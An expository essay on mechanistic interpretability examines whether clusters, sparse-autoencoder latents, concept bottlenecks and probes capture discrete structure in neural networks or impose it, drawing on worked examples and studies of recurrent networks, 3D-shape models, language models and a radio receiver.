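# What interpretability loses by forcing continuous representations into discrete categories

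## The question and the four methods

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the network's internal computation to answer these questions. Engineers design the training procedure but not the computation it produces, so researchers start without a list of parts and have to work from numbers. For each input, every layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the layer's activation for that input.

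We can read an activation as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per entry in the list. Each input gives one point, and a large collection of inputs gives a cloud whose shape depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. Points can differ by any amount in any direction, but interpretability mostly describes them using separate items, called units, such as cluster 12, dictionary entry 4,071, the concept "has wings", or a direction labelled "truthful". The question is whether a given unit reflects structure in the model or a choice the analyst made.

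Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the task as carving a network "at its joints", meaning at its natural boundaries. The obvious units are single neurons and attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, but both tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Analysts therefore have to construct their own units, which involves making assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field should state these assumptions, because otherwise researchers cannot tell an empirical obstacle from an artefact of their own explanatory scheme. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point to growing evidence that many concepts lie along manifolds, which are curves or surfaces that activations follow as a quantity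 such as a temperature or a date varies. Dividing a manifold into discrete units could create such artefacts, because a continuous curve has no natural boundaries.

### Four ways of making units

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. An analyst can break the network's activity into pieces and then ask what each piece does, or start with a set of concepts and look for the pieces that match them. Clustering and sparse dictionaries take the first approach, while concept bottlenecks and linear probes take the second.

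The standard clustering algorithm, k-means, stands in for every activation with the nearest of k centres. It looks for the centres c₁, …, c_k that make the average squared distance as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

In *Clustering Stability*, von Luxburg (2010) describes the k-means algorithm as alternating between two steps. It assigns each point to the closest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its points. It stops when nothing changes, generally at a local optimum that depends on where the centres started. The analyst chooses k, the layer, the sample of inputs and the measure of distance. The algorithm makes activations discrete in a single step, by giving each activation one of k labels, which records only which cluster it belongs to.

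A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

z = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry, or latent, has a direction (a column of W_dec) and a strength on the present input (a number in z). Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for using many latents:

Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity(z)

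The function ρ sets most strengths to zero. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) lists three common versions: ReLU removes negative values, JumpReLU removes everything below a threshold, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because the analyst sets the number of active latents directly. The analyst also fixes the dictionary size. Each latent's strength is continuous, but the list of latents and the split between active and silent are discrete. After training, a person or a program reads the inputs on which a latent is strongest and gives it a name, which is another discrete step.

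Budd and colleagues also show that k-means and SAEs are more closely related than they appear. The choice of active latents divides activation space into regions, and within each region the SAE applies a single linear map plus a constant. Keeping only the constant gives k-means. So an SAE still divides the space, but it preserves some of the variation within each region. The SAE's design determines how much variation it preserves and in which directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE architecture assumes a particular arrangement of concepts, and that this assumption determines what the SAE can extract and what it may miss entirely.

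A concept bottleneck model (CBM) differs from the other methods in that the analyst builds the units into the model. One part, g, maps the input to scores on a list of named concepts, and a second part, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(input))

In the usual joint training, the loss adds the error on the answer to the error on the concept labels. For a bird classifier, the list of concepts might include "hooked beak" and "red wing", and people mark each training image yes or no for each concept. The model's concept scores are continuous, but the list and the labels are discrete. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that such a model cannot discover a concept that is not on the list, and that it is less accurate when the list leaves out something relevant.

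A linear probe is the simplest of the four. The analyst collects activations, labels each one for some property, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that the score

s = w·x + b

predicts the label. For a yes-or-no property, logistic regression turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a threshold turns the probability into a verdict. The analyst fixes the property, the labelled examples and the layer. The score itself varies smoothly; the labels and the threshold do the cutting. If the label is a quantity such as a year, a regression probe can dispense with both, and the only discrete choice left is which property to ask about.

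### What a category drops

When a unit does not fit, it can lose three different things, and they call for different remedies.

One thing that can be lost is position within the unit. Suppose a latent labelled "hot weather" is active on two texts, one about a 36-degree day and one about a 39-degree day. Both get the same label, but the latent's strength may well differ between them, which would preserve the difference. A k-means label has no strength attached, so it doesn't preserve the difference.

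Discrete labels can also lose the relations between units. Seven labels for the days of the week do not record that Tuesday is next to Wednesday, or that Sunday leads back to Monday. The methods often keep this information, since cluster centres have positions and latents have directions, and an analyst can measure which are close. It is lost when someone reports only the labels and leaves out the geometry.

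Boundaries can also fall in arbitrary places. Medical statisticians know this problem well because doctors often sort patients into risk groups by blood count or age. *Prognostic study of continuous variables*, on childhood leukaemia, points out that a cut-off treats two patients just either side of it as less alike than two patients at opposite ends of the same group. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, a review of statistical practice, equates splitting a continuous variable in two with losing a third of the data, and adds that the split creates unrealistic steps in the predicted risk. Cutting at the median has the further problem that each study gets its own cut-off, which depends on the patients it enrolled. Cluster boundaries also depend on the sample.

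### A circle cut into arcs

All three losses appear in an example that can be worked out by hand. Points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, as activations might be if a model tracked the time of day on a 24-hour dial. We cut the circle into k equal arcs and replace each point with the mean of the points in its arc.

An arc that spans an angle of 2π/k has its mean on the line through its midpoint, at a distance r = sin(π/k)/(π/k) from the centre of the circle. This is always less than 1, because averaging points on a curve pulls the result inwards. The mean squared distance from the points of an arc to their mean is 1 − r². The variance of the whole circle about its centre is 1, so the share of variance lost is

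1 − (sin(π/k) / (π/k))²

*Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury, 2018) proves that no other choice of k centres gives a smaller loss. The table compares this loss with the loss for points in four tight clusters at the corners of a square inside the same circle.

| k | Share lost, even circle | Share lost, four tight bunches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
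| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.19 | about 0 |
| 5 | 0.12 | about 0 |
| 7 | 0.065 | about 0 |
| 14 | 0.017 | about 0 |

With four bunches, the loss falls to almost nothing at k = 4 and stays there, so the data determine the number of clusters. On the even circle, the loss keeps shrinking roughly as π²/(3k²), so doubling the number of arcs cuts it to about a quarter. No k stands out, and the number of clusters an analyst reports reflects how much variance they want to keep, not any structure in the circle. Keeping 90 per cent takes six clusters, and keeping 98 per cent takes thirteen.

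The positions of the boundaries are just as arbitrary, because rotating all the arcs by any angle leaves the loss unchanged. In the bunched case a boundary can also move, but it moves through empty space, so no point changes its label.

An SAE also depends on the analyst's choices, although it can do much better. Suppose it has four latents that point up, down, left and right. If TopK allows two of them to be active, they reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, since a point in the upper right is a combination of "up" and "right". If TopK allows only one, the same four latents lose about 18 per cent of the variance, hardly less than k-means with four centres. The difference comes entirely from the number of active latents, which the analyst sets. Even when the reconstruction is perfect, the four directions are arbitrary, because rotating them all together would work just as well. Low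 error alone is therefore poor evidence that the model itself uses those units.

### Five checks

Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish the circle from the bunches. Researchers use five kinds of check, each with limits on what it can show.

The check that takes the least work is to run the method again from another random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of a training run, and see whether the unit recurs. A unit that recurs doesn't depend on the starting point, but it may still be an artifact of the method. Von Luxburg reviews a theorem about an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution. It shows that, with enough data, the clusters are perfectly stable whenever there is a single best solution, whether or not k is "correct". The even circle has infinitely many equally good solutions, so it fails the check for every k above 1. But if the circle is squashed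 slightly into an ellipse, the best division into two is unique, a cut across the long axis. Every large sample will then reproduce that cut, even though the data has no gap there. Von Luxburg adds that ordinary k-means, which gets stuck in local optima, does tend to become unstable when k exceeds the number of well-separated clusters. Failing the check doesn't rule out real structure either, because the circle is real even though no particular arc of it recurs.

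One test is whether a unit persists when the number of units changes. If three of the four bunches survive unchanged at k = 5 while the fourth splits at random, the analyst's choice of k did not create the bunches. On the circle, going from seven arcs to eight moves nearly every boundary. Going from seven to fourteen is more misleading. If the new arcs are aligned with the old ones, each old arc divides neatly into two, which looks like a general category splitting into subtypes even though the circle has none.

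Results can also be compared across datasets and methods. Agreement rules out quirks of one sample or one algorithm, but it is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption, because they can then make the same mistake. Many methods do share assumptions. For example, k-means and SAEs both minimise squared reconstruction error, and SAEs and linear probes both represent features as linear directions.

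In the random control, the analyst applies the method to an untrained network or to randomly drawn directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which a dead salmon was placed in a brain scanner and shown pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the day found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. The paper collects similar cases from AI, where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. A unit that beats the control depends on something the network learned in training, but that could still be a continuous structure such as a circle. If training created the circle, any set of arcs on it will beat a random network, even if the boundaries between the arcs are arbitrary.

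The most demanding check is to change the activation along the unit and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Success shows that the unit affects what the model does, which none of the other checks can show, but it does not show that the unit is unique. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where adding or removing one direction makes a language model more or less likely to decline a request. Other structures may also carry refusal, and the successful intervention does not rule them out. Success also does not show that the unit is discrete. Moving an activation on the time-of-day circle from the mean of one quarter to the mean of the next should shift the model's answers by about six hours, wherever the quarters begin. A better test of discreteness is to move the activation in small steps. The boundary is part of the model if the output stays constant and then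 jumps there, and was imposed by the analyst if the output changes gradually.

### The strong and the weak feature hypothesis

How much to expect from these checks depends on what one thinks models are made of. The usual answer is "features", but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the word is used for individual neurons, directions, dictionary entries and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour). Calling a dictionary entry a feature assumes that it captures a property the model itself represents, which ought to be an open question. It is safer to call the entry an SAE has learned a "latent", keep "feature" for a property the model represents, and then ask whether the latent captures the feature.

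The best-known view of how models represent features is the linear representation hypothesis. In Barez and colleagues' version, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ in activation space. The projection φ·x measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, trace the idea to 2013 work that found linear structure in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. They distinguish two claims. Linear representation, which an SAE's decoder relies on, means that the activation is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility, which a probe tests, means that a linear readout can recover each feature from that sum. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. If only s out of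 m possible features are present at a time, classical results imply that on the order of s·log(m/s) neurons are enough to store them all, provided that the decoder may be nonlinear. This is one reason to think that a network could hold many more features than it has neurons, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis.

A direction can be present to any degree, so nothing described so far is discrete. Discreteness comes from the stronger claim that every activation is a sum of directions from one definite list, and that the list accounts for everything. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, then working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguished weak and strong versions of the idea. Smith accepted the weak version, that some or many of the features networks use are directions. The strong version extends this to all or nearly all features. The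 strong feature hypothesis also assumes that each direction has a single meaning which a person can understand in isolation, so a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. One proposed route to safe AI is to list all of a model's features and check whether any is dangerous, but this check cannot rule out dangerous features if the catalogue is incomplete.

Part of Smith's argument is about what counts as one feature. Is "dog" simple, or is it a compound of breeds? If "greyhound" is also a feature, which of the two is more basic? Suppose a toy model uses six directions to represent coloured shapes, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with spare capacity may instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours this, because each coloured shape then activates one latent instead of two. In the limit, a dictionary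 could have one latent for every data point, which would explain nothing.

The rest of the case is about computation that no catalogue would contain. A program may keep a counter for its own loops, which has a clear role but no meaning in terms of the input. It may also have no explicit representation of the thing one is looking for. Smith takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with a chess engine that prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep came out better. The engine acts on this preference but may not store the reasons for it anywhere. Similarly, finding a latent that is active on Arabic text shows how a model stores the fact that the text is Arabic, but not how the model computes it.

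One reader of the essay argued that wherever a network must make a decision, there will be a direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, which is a reason to expect directions for at least the properties that matter to behaviour. Another doubted that anyone could tell a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that did not fit the strong hypothesis would be evidence against it, and that if the hypothesis is true, a wide enough, well-tuned SAE should converge on one set of "ground truth" features. Smith knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models. The seed and size checks test whether SAEs converge in this way.

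In a later review of the essay, Smith regrets its cautious title and says that "is wrong" would have been better, but sees SAEs as useful for exploration and approximation. Barez and colleagues similarly call linear representation a useful approximation that holds in some settings. On this weaker view, features are useful descriptions, and each needs its own justification. It seems the better supported of the two views, but it doesn't rule out exact features. Smith's arguments count against a complete catalogue of features, and an incomplete one can still contain entries that are exactly right. For example, a network trained on a task with a handful of distinct states may well represent them in separate clusters with empty space between them.

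## Networks whose internal states are close to discrete

A finite automaton, one of the simplest machines with a memory, is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each time it reads a symbol, it moves to a state that depends only on that symbol and its current state. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It switches between them whenever it reads a one and stays in the same state when it reads a zero.

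Researchers can train a neural network on the same task and then look for the two states inside it. They usually choose a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and computes each new activation h from the previous one and the new symbol x:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

The network's answer depends only on the activation h_t, so h_t holds all the information the network retains about the string. The analyst also knows exactly which states the task requires, and how many. The number of units is known in few other interpretability cases.

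### Clustering networks that imitate automata

*Representing Formal Languages*, a 2019 comparison of recurrent networks and automata, traces the practice of clustering a network's activations back to the early 1990s. Researchers treated each cluster as a state and recorded which cluster the network moved to after each symbol. This method assumes that activations group by state, and one critic warned in 1993 that dividing the space this way loses information.

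Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested the assumption on 59 automata with up to 12 states. For each automaton they trained 24 networks, two for every combination of four network types and three sizes, on 50,000 random strings of up to 15 symbols. They kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80 per cent accurate on new strings. They then ran 2,000 more strings through each network and its automaton, which gave about 10,000 activations per network, each paired with the automaton's state at that step. They gave the clustering algorithms only the activations and used the states afterwards to score the results.

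The score, called ambiguity, measures how mixed a cluster is. If a share p_q of a cluster's activations belongs to state q, and the automaton has n states, the cluster's ambiguity is

−Σ_q p_q log_n p_q

A cluster's ambiguity is 0 when all its activations belong to the same state, and 1 when they are split equally among all n states. In a four-state automaton, a cluster that is half one state and half another has an ambiguity of 0.5. The ambiguity of a clustering is the average over its clusters, weighted by size, and a clustering is perfect if this average is 0.

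| Method and setting | Average number of clusters | Mean ambiguity | Networks clustered perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, k = n − 1 | 7.5 | 0.43 | 3% |
| k-means, k = n | 8.5 | 0.40 | 4% |
| k-means, k = 2n | 16 | 0.20 | 15% |
| k-means, k = 4n | 33 | 0.07 | 32% |
| k-means, k = 6n | 50 | 0.03 | 47% |
| k-means, k = 8n | 67 | 0.02 | 58% |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 0.05 | 47% |
| Mean shift, half the default width | 37 | 0.07 | 28% |
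| Mean shift, an eighth of the default width | 391 | 0.005 | 99% |

With eight clusters per state, k-means was perfect for 783 of the 1,350 networks (58 per cent). With one cluster per state it was perfect for only 49, so hardly any network kept each state in a single cluster that k-means could find. Even 49 is probably too high, because k-means was also perfect for 42 networks with only n − 1 clusters for n states. That is impossible if the sample contains activations from all n states, so the sample probably missed a state in those cases.

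More clusters make a perfect score easier to reach, and a clustering with one activation per cluster always gets one. This explains most of the success of mean shift, which places clusters at peaks in the density of points. Muškardin and colleagues ran it on a quarter of the sample, about 2,500 activations. Its narrowest setting produced up to 1,448 clusters, and they concede that such a clustering hardly groups anything.

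The k-means result is harder to dismiss, because 67 clusters for 10,000 activations average about 150 activations each. K-means also places its boundaries without knowing the states. If there were no gap between the activations of two states, some cluster would very likely contain both. A perfect score therefore suggests there is empty space between the states.

The other 42 per cent of networks are not all counterexamples. Logistic regression, which did receive the states as labels, separated them perfectly in 91 per cent of networks. So in at least a third of the networks, flat boundaries could separate the states perfectly but k-means with 8n clusters did not. The type of network also mattered. K-means with 8n clusters was perfect for at least three quarters of the gated recurrent units (GRUs), which control how much of the old activation to keep. However, its worst score on any network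 was 0.67, and Muškardin and colleagues warn against relying on clustering alone where safety is at stake. An analyst who does not know n also cannot use it to choose k.

### Why extra clusters can be harmless

Muškardin and colleagues also set a network's weights by hand so that it would reproduce a given automaton. The hand-built network forms one cluster for each transition, meaning each pair of a state and the symbol read in it. For the odd-or-even task this gives four clusters:

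| Previous state | Symbol read | New state |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even |
| odd | 1 | even |
| odd | 0 | odd |
| even | 1 | odd |

Two clusters stand for "even" and two for "odd". The network also records how it arrived at a state, but this record has no effect on its later answers. An analyst can turn the four clusters into a four-state automaton and then apply a standard procedure called minimisation, which merges states that give the same answers for all further input. This produces the original two-state automaton. The automata that Muškardin and colleagues extracted from perfect clusterings of trained networks were also larger than the originals, and minimisation reduced them to the originals.

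Extra clusters are harmless in this way only if each cluster contains a single state. Minimisation can merge two clusters that represent the same state, but it can't separate "even" from "odd" once they share a cluster. The number of clusters also may not match the number of separate groups of activations. Two clusters for one state may be two separate groups, as in the hand-built network, or a single group that k-means has cut in half, and the score is perfect in both cases.

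### How training produces the states

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) later explained where both the states and the surplus come from. They trained a recurrent network on the odd-or-even task with every string of up to ten symbols and repeatedly extracted an automaton during training. They did not choose a number of clusters. Instead, they treated each string's activation as a state and gave two strings the same state when their activations coincided.

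At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every string, so the network was memorising. Around the time the training error reached zero, activations began to merge, until only a finite set of states remained. The network then gave correct answers on much longer strings, including some of 10,000 symbols.

Merging happens because the output varies smoothly with the activation. Suppose two strings require the same answer, their activations are close together, and the network is right about only one of them. Moving the other activation towards the correct one reduces the error. Van Rossem and Saxe derive two conditions for a pair of strings to merge completely. The strings must require the same output after every continuation in the training data, and

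C < N · G^(r − m)

Here N is the number of continuations, r is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter string, G is the scale of the initial weights (below 1), and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. Merging therefore needs enough data, small initial weights and long enough strings. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. Many pairs of short strings never merged, which left surplus states, but minimisation again reduced the automaton to two states. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network fitted its training strings but did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols.

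This is good evidence that the states belong to the model, since they appear without anyone choosing a k, and they appear when what the network can do changes. It is less clear how far the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on modular subtraction, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. They found no clear merging in its hidden layer, but they did find merging in its attention pattern.

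Recurrent networks can also behave discretely without having discrete activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks that learned to imitate a process with random jumps between a few states. Their activations produced the jumps by moving continuously around closed orbits, driven by random input. Wiles, Blair and Bodén had earlier shown in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which requires unlimited counting. The networks handle such languages through the path their activations follow, which clustering would cut into arbitrary pieces.

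Natural text is a harder case for automata too. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) clustered the activations of networks that classified the sentiment of film reviews and other texts. On average, automata from an earlier deterministic method agreed with the networks less than 60 per cent of the time. Attaching probabilities to the transitions raised this to over 90 per cent. The new method adjusts the number of clusters until the automaton is as accurate as the user requires, so the number of states depends partly on how much error the user will accept, as the number of arcs did on the circle. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) still merges states according to a similarity threshold that the analyst sets.

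### A sparse dictionary for 3D shapes

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that Dora-VAE, a model of 3D shapes, represents position in space in discrete states. This is unexpected because position has no natural boundaries. Dora-VAE compresses an object into a set of activations, each tied to one point of the object, and then rebuilds the object from them. The researchers used 4,096 activations per object for 53,000 objects, and trained an SAE with 512 latents, of which an average of eight were active per activation.

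Three latents, one per axis, could in principle have recorded position on a sliding scale. Instead, most latents were active in stripes, each covering one or more bands along a single axis. To test whether these bands mattered to the model, Miao and colleagues removed latents gradually. If a latent has strength α and direction w, they replaced the activation z with

z′ = z − t·α·w

and raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step they let the model rebuild the object and measured the squared error. They did this for 16 latents per object, about 848,000 removals in all.

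The error typically stayed low, rose quickly over a short range of t, and then levelled off. The rise was sharper for latents with a larger total effect. Similarly, in pictures of the rebuilt objects, parts of a shape disappeared and reappeared elsewhere as one latent faded, without sliding across the space between. In another test, Miao and colleagues replaced one latent with another that responded to a different band of heights, and a cobblestone path moved to the new height and kept its form.

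The pictures are stronger evidence than the error curves. If the output changed in proportion to t, the squared error would grow roughly as t², so a slow start is unsurprising. The levelling off at the end is more informative, but it could also happen if a part slid smoothly away from its old position, because the error would stop growing once the part no longer overlapped that position. Only the pictures rule out sliding, and they cover few examples. The decoder may also contribute to the abruptness, because it predicts whether each point in space is inside the object, which is close to a yes-or-no question.

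The SAE probably did not produce the sudden transitions. Miao and colleagues subtracted each latent's contribution from the model's own activation and used the model's own decoder, so the SAE's reconstruction errors played no part. But the directions they removed came from the SAE, and removing random vectors of the same length would show whether those directions are special.

An SAE with many latents, few of them active at once, can tile a continuous quantity, meaning that each latent responds to one stretch of it. Miao and colleagues trained ten SAEs on different subsets of the data and compared their latents on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The average similarity was 0.42 with 256 latents, 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect this is because position can be tiled in many ways. If so, the model does not determine where one latent's stripe ends and the next begins.

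Miao and colleagues do answer one objection about SAE artefacts, but it concerns where the curve is steepest, not the stripes. The steepest part came near the middle for latents with large effects and nearer one end for latents with small effects. They checked whether a latent's average strength, or how often it was active, could explain this shift by biasing the SAE. Both explained much less of the shift than the size of the latent's effect did. This supports their view that the shift comes from the model, but does not test whether the stripes also come from the model.

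They also suggest why a model might learn discrete features. During training, the update to a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's strength on each input. Positions where the feature is strong therefore shape its direction most, and the feature may come to specialise in them. This is a conjecture about training, and the experiments measure only the finished model. Removing a latent takes the activation from "present" to "absent", which does not necessarily cross the boundary between neighbouring stripes. Moving an activation in small steps from one stripe into the next would test the boundaries more directly.

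### Grammar and reference in language models

Parts of language are nearly discrete. An English speaker has to choose between "is" and "are", while "fast" and "swift" differ by shades of meaning. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that language models reflect this mixture, and reviews evidence that they process much of grammar in a near-discrete way.

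Some of this evidence comes from single neurons. In 2019, Bau and colleagues changed one neuron's value in a translation model, and the French verb in the output switched from past to present tense. Later work found neurons in other models that respond to particular verb forms, and one that responds to negation. Attention heads can also specialise. In BERT, a language model from 2018, one head links a possessive such as "its" to its noun even when several words separate them.

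Larger groups of components can carry out a recognisable procedure. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this in 2023 to a circuit in which some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and others copy the name that remains. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in 2024 that the model Gemma 2B uses the same circuit for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish.

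There is less evidence on reference, meaning which person or thing a word picks out. Reference is largely discrete in language. For example, two people called Elizabeth Blackburn are distinct, however similar they are. BERT has an attention head that links a pronoun sharply to the earlier word it refers to, but Boleda calls the evidence outside syntax tentative.

The strength of this evidence depends on what "near-discrete" means. Boleda applies the term when a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way, and concedes that this definition is fuzzy. It concerns where the information is and what it does, but does not require separate values with gaps between them, so a neuron that tracked temperature on a continuous scale could meet it. The sharp attention heads are closer to discrete in the stricter sense, because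 they put nearly all their weight on one word.

The parts are also less separate than a list of examples suggests. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over. Another analysis found that about 90 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated things. Boleda replies that the other 10 per cent are still striking, since the architecture doesn't force a head to have only one function.

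The argument that one model can hold both discrete and continuous structure rests on the nonlinear functions inside it. A simple example is the sigmoid, which logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. Its output changes smoothly for inputs near 0, but stays close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. Training can push a component into either range or leave it in between, so a model can treat verb tense as nearly discrete and word meaning as continuous. Subject-verb agreement can involve both kinds of structure. English speakers accept both "a group of students is crossing" and "a group of students are crossing" because "group" is grammatically singular but plural in meaning.

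## Choosing how many clusters a model's activations have

Unless a task has a known number of states, nobody knows how many groups of activations to expect, or whether the activations form groups at all. Most clustering algorithms return groups either way, so it is hard to tell whether those groups were already in the activations.

### A radio receiver without groups

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied DeepRx, a neural network that estimates the transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal. They grouped signals with similar activations, hoping to find the concepts each layer had learned. The signals came from a simulator, so the researchers knew the conditions behind each one. These included the user's speed, the delay spread (how far apart in time the signal's echoes arrive)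 and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares signal strength with noise strength in decibels (dB).

Tuononen and colleagues recorded DeepRx's activations for 40,000 signals. Each layer of DeepRx has several channels, and each channel computes one quantity at many times and frequencies. An earlier version of the method replaced each channel with its average. Tuononen and colleagues kept more detail. They rescaled every channel to the same average and spread, then recorded how common values were near each of ten points. This gave every signal a set of small histograms, and the distance between two signals was how much their histograms differed.

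They then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. It doesn't need a k, and it can leave points unclustered. But the analyst still chooses the minimum cluster size and whether to prefer clusters that persist over a wide range of densities or the finest ones available. The table gives the number of clusters in one layer under different settings. For the last column, they first compressed the data to five dimensions with UMAP.

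| Smallest cluster allowed | Persistent clusters | Finest clusters | Persistent clusters after UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 580 | 2,430 |
| 5 | 8 | 91 | 1,014 |
| 7 | 10 | 33 | 579 |
| 9 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

An analyst could report almost any number of clusters from this layer, depending on the settings. The settings that produced the finest clusters left 93 to 99 per cent of the signals out of every cluster. When Tuononen and colleagues chose settings that left out as few signals as possible, nearly everything fell into one cluster. Even with eight clusters, one held 33,063 signals, the other seven held between 5 and 14 each, and 6,885 signals belonged to none. The large cluster had a mean SNR of 7.5 dB and a standard deviation of 10.1 dB. The simulator drew SNRs uniformly from −10 to 25 dB, which gives the same mean and standard deviation, so the large cluster covered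 the whole range. The clusters scored 0.01 on a measure of density and separation, where 1 is the best possible.

The stronger evidence against clusters is a map of the activations, since a failed search for clusters could just mean that the method was too weak. The researchers used UMAP to plot the activations in two dimensions and coloured each signal by its SNR. They saw a continuous surface along which SNR changed gradually, with two branches at high SNR that joined at low SNR. Speed and delay spread showed little pattern on the map, and separate networks trained to predict either one from the activations failed on new signals. The gradual change also makes engineering sense, since conventional receivers adjust to noise smoothly, without thresholds between regimes.

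UMAP can tear continuous data into pieces, so its maps need some caution. In DeepRx's last block, clustering after UMAP gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning, compared with 139 without UMAP. But tearing would create false gaps, so it can't explain a surface that stays in one piece. Maps of the raw activations from two layers also showed the same gradient.

This is a good test because the inputs were spread evenly across SNRs, so any gap in the activations would have had to come from the network. Most datasets are less even. If the simulator had produced only signals at 0 and 20 dB, the activations would probably have formed two groups, even in a network that represents noise level continuously. Clusters can therefore come from the sample of inputs as well as from the model or the clustering algorithm.

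Tuononen and colleagues also found a use for their clusters. They fed DeepRx signals with much longer echoes than any in its training and checked whether these fell inside a cluster. Only two did, compared with 79 per cent of ordinary new signals. So the clustering can detect unfamiliar signals, at least in the one scenario they tested. It can do this although the layer has no distinct groups, because detection only requires an outline of the familiar region, which one big cluster provides.

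### Sorting the steps of a model's reasoning

Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering seem a better place to look for categories. People readily describe this reasoning as discrete steps, such as restating the problem, calculating, or checking a result. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) derived the categories from the activations of nine of these "thinking models".

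They gave each model 12,102 exam questions from many subjects, which produced about 430,000 sentences of reasoning, and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained SAEs on these averages, with 5 to 50 latents, three of them active per sentence. SAEs for language models usually have thousands of latents or more, but they kept theirs small so that each latent would stand for one kind of reasoning step. Another language model read 200 sentences for each latent, then named and described it.

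To choose the dictionary size, Venhoff and colleagues trained SAEs of ten sizes at six layers of each model and scored the resulting categories in three ways. A language model judged whether it could recognise members of a category from its description, how well sentences fitted their assigned categories, and how many pairs of categories were clearly different. The average score rose with dictionary size, so they looked for an elbow, the point after which more categories add little. They saw it at 10 to 20 categories for the models as a whole and at fewer for some individual models, and chose sizes from 5 to 15.

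All three scores depend on the written descriptions, so they measure the activations only indirectly. The researchers also tried a geometric measure, the similarity between the latents' directions. They dropped it because the directions were nearly parallel at every setting, so it could not distinguish a good set of categories from a bad one. They rescaled the three scores so that each model's worst setting got 0 and its best got 1, which makes the elbow look equally pronounced whether the original difference was large or small.

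Some of the categories look like arbitrary divisions. The set for one model, ORZ-7B, includes both "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps", and the set for the larger ORZ-32B includes both "Performing Calculations" and "Numeric Calculation Steps". A smaller dictionary might well have merged each pair, and a larger one might have split them further. Other categories depend on the exam questions. The smallest model has a category for "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which would be unlikely to have appeared if the exam had contained no law.

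The names are also less certain than they appear in the list. A person who labelled the 15 categories of ORZ-7B without seeing the language model's names agreed with them fully on eight, partly on six and not at all on one. The person tended to name the subject matter where the language model had named the type of reasoning. For example, the person's "Calculate physical properties" and the language model's "Applying Known Formulas" both fit the same sentences.

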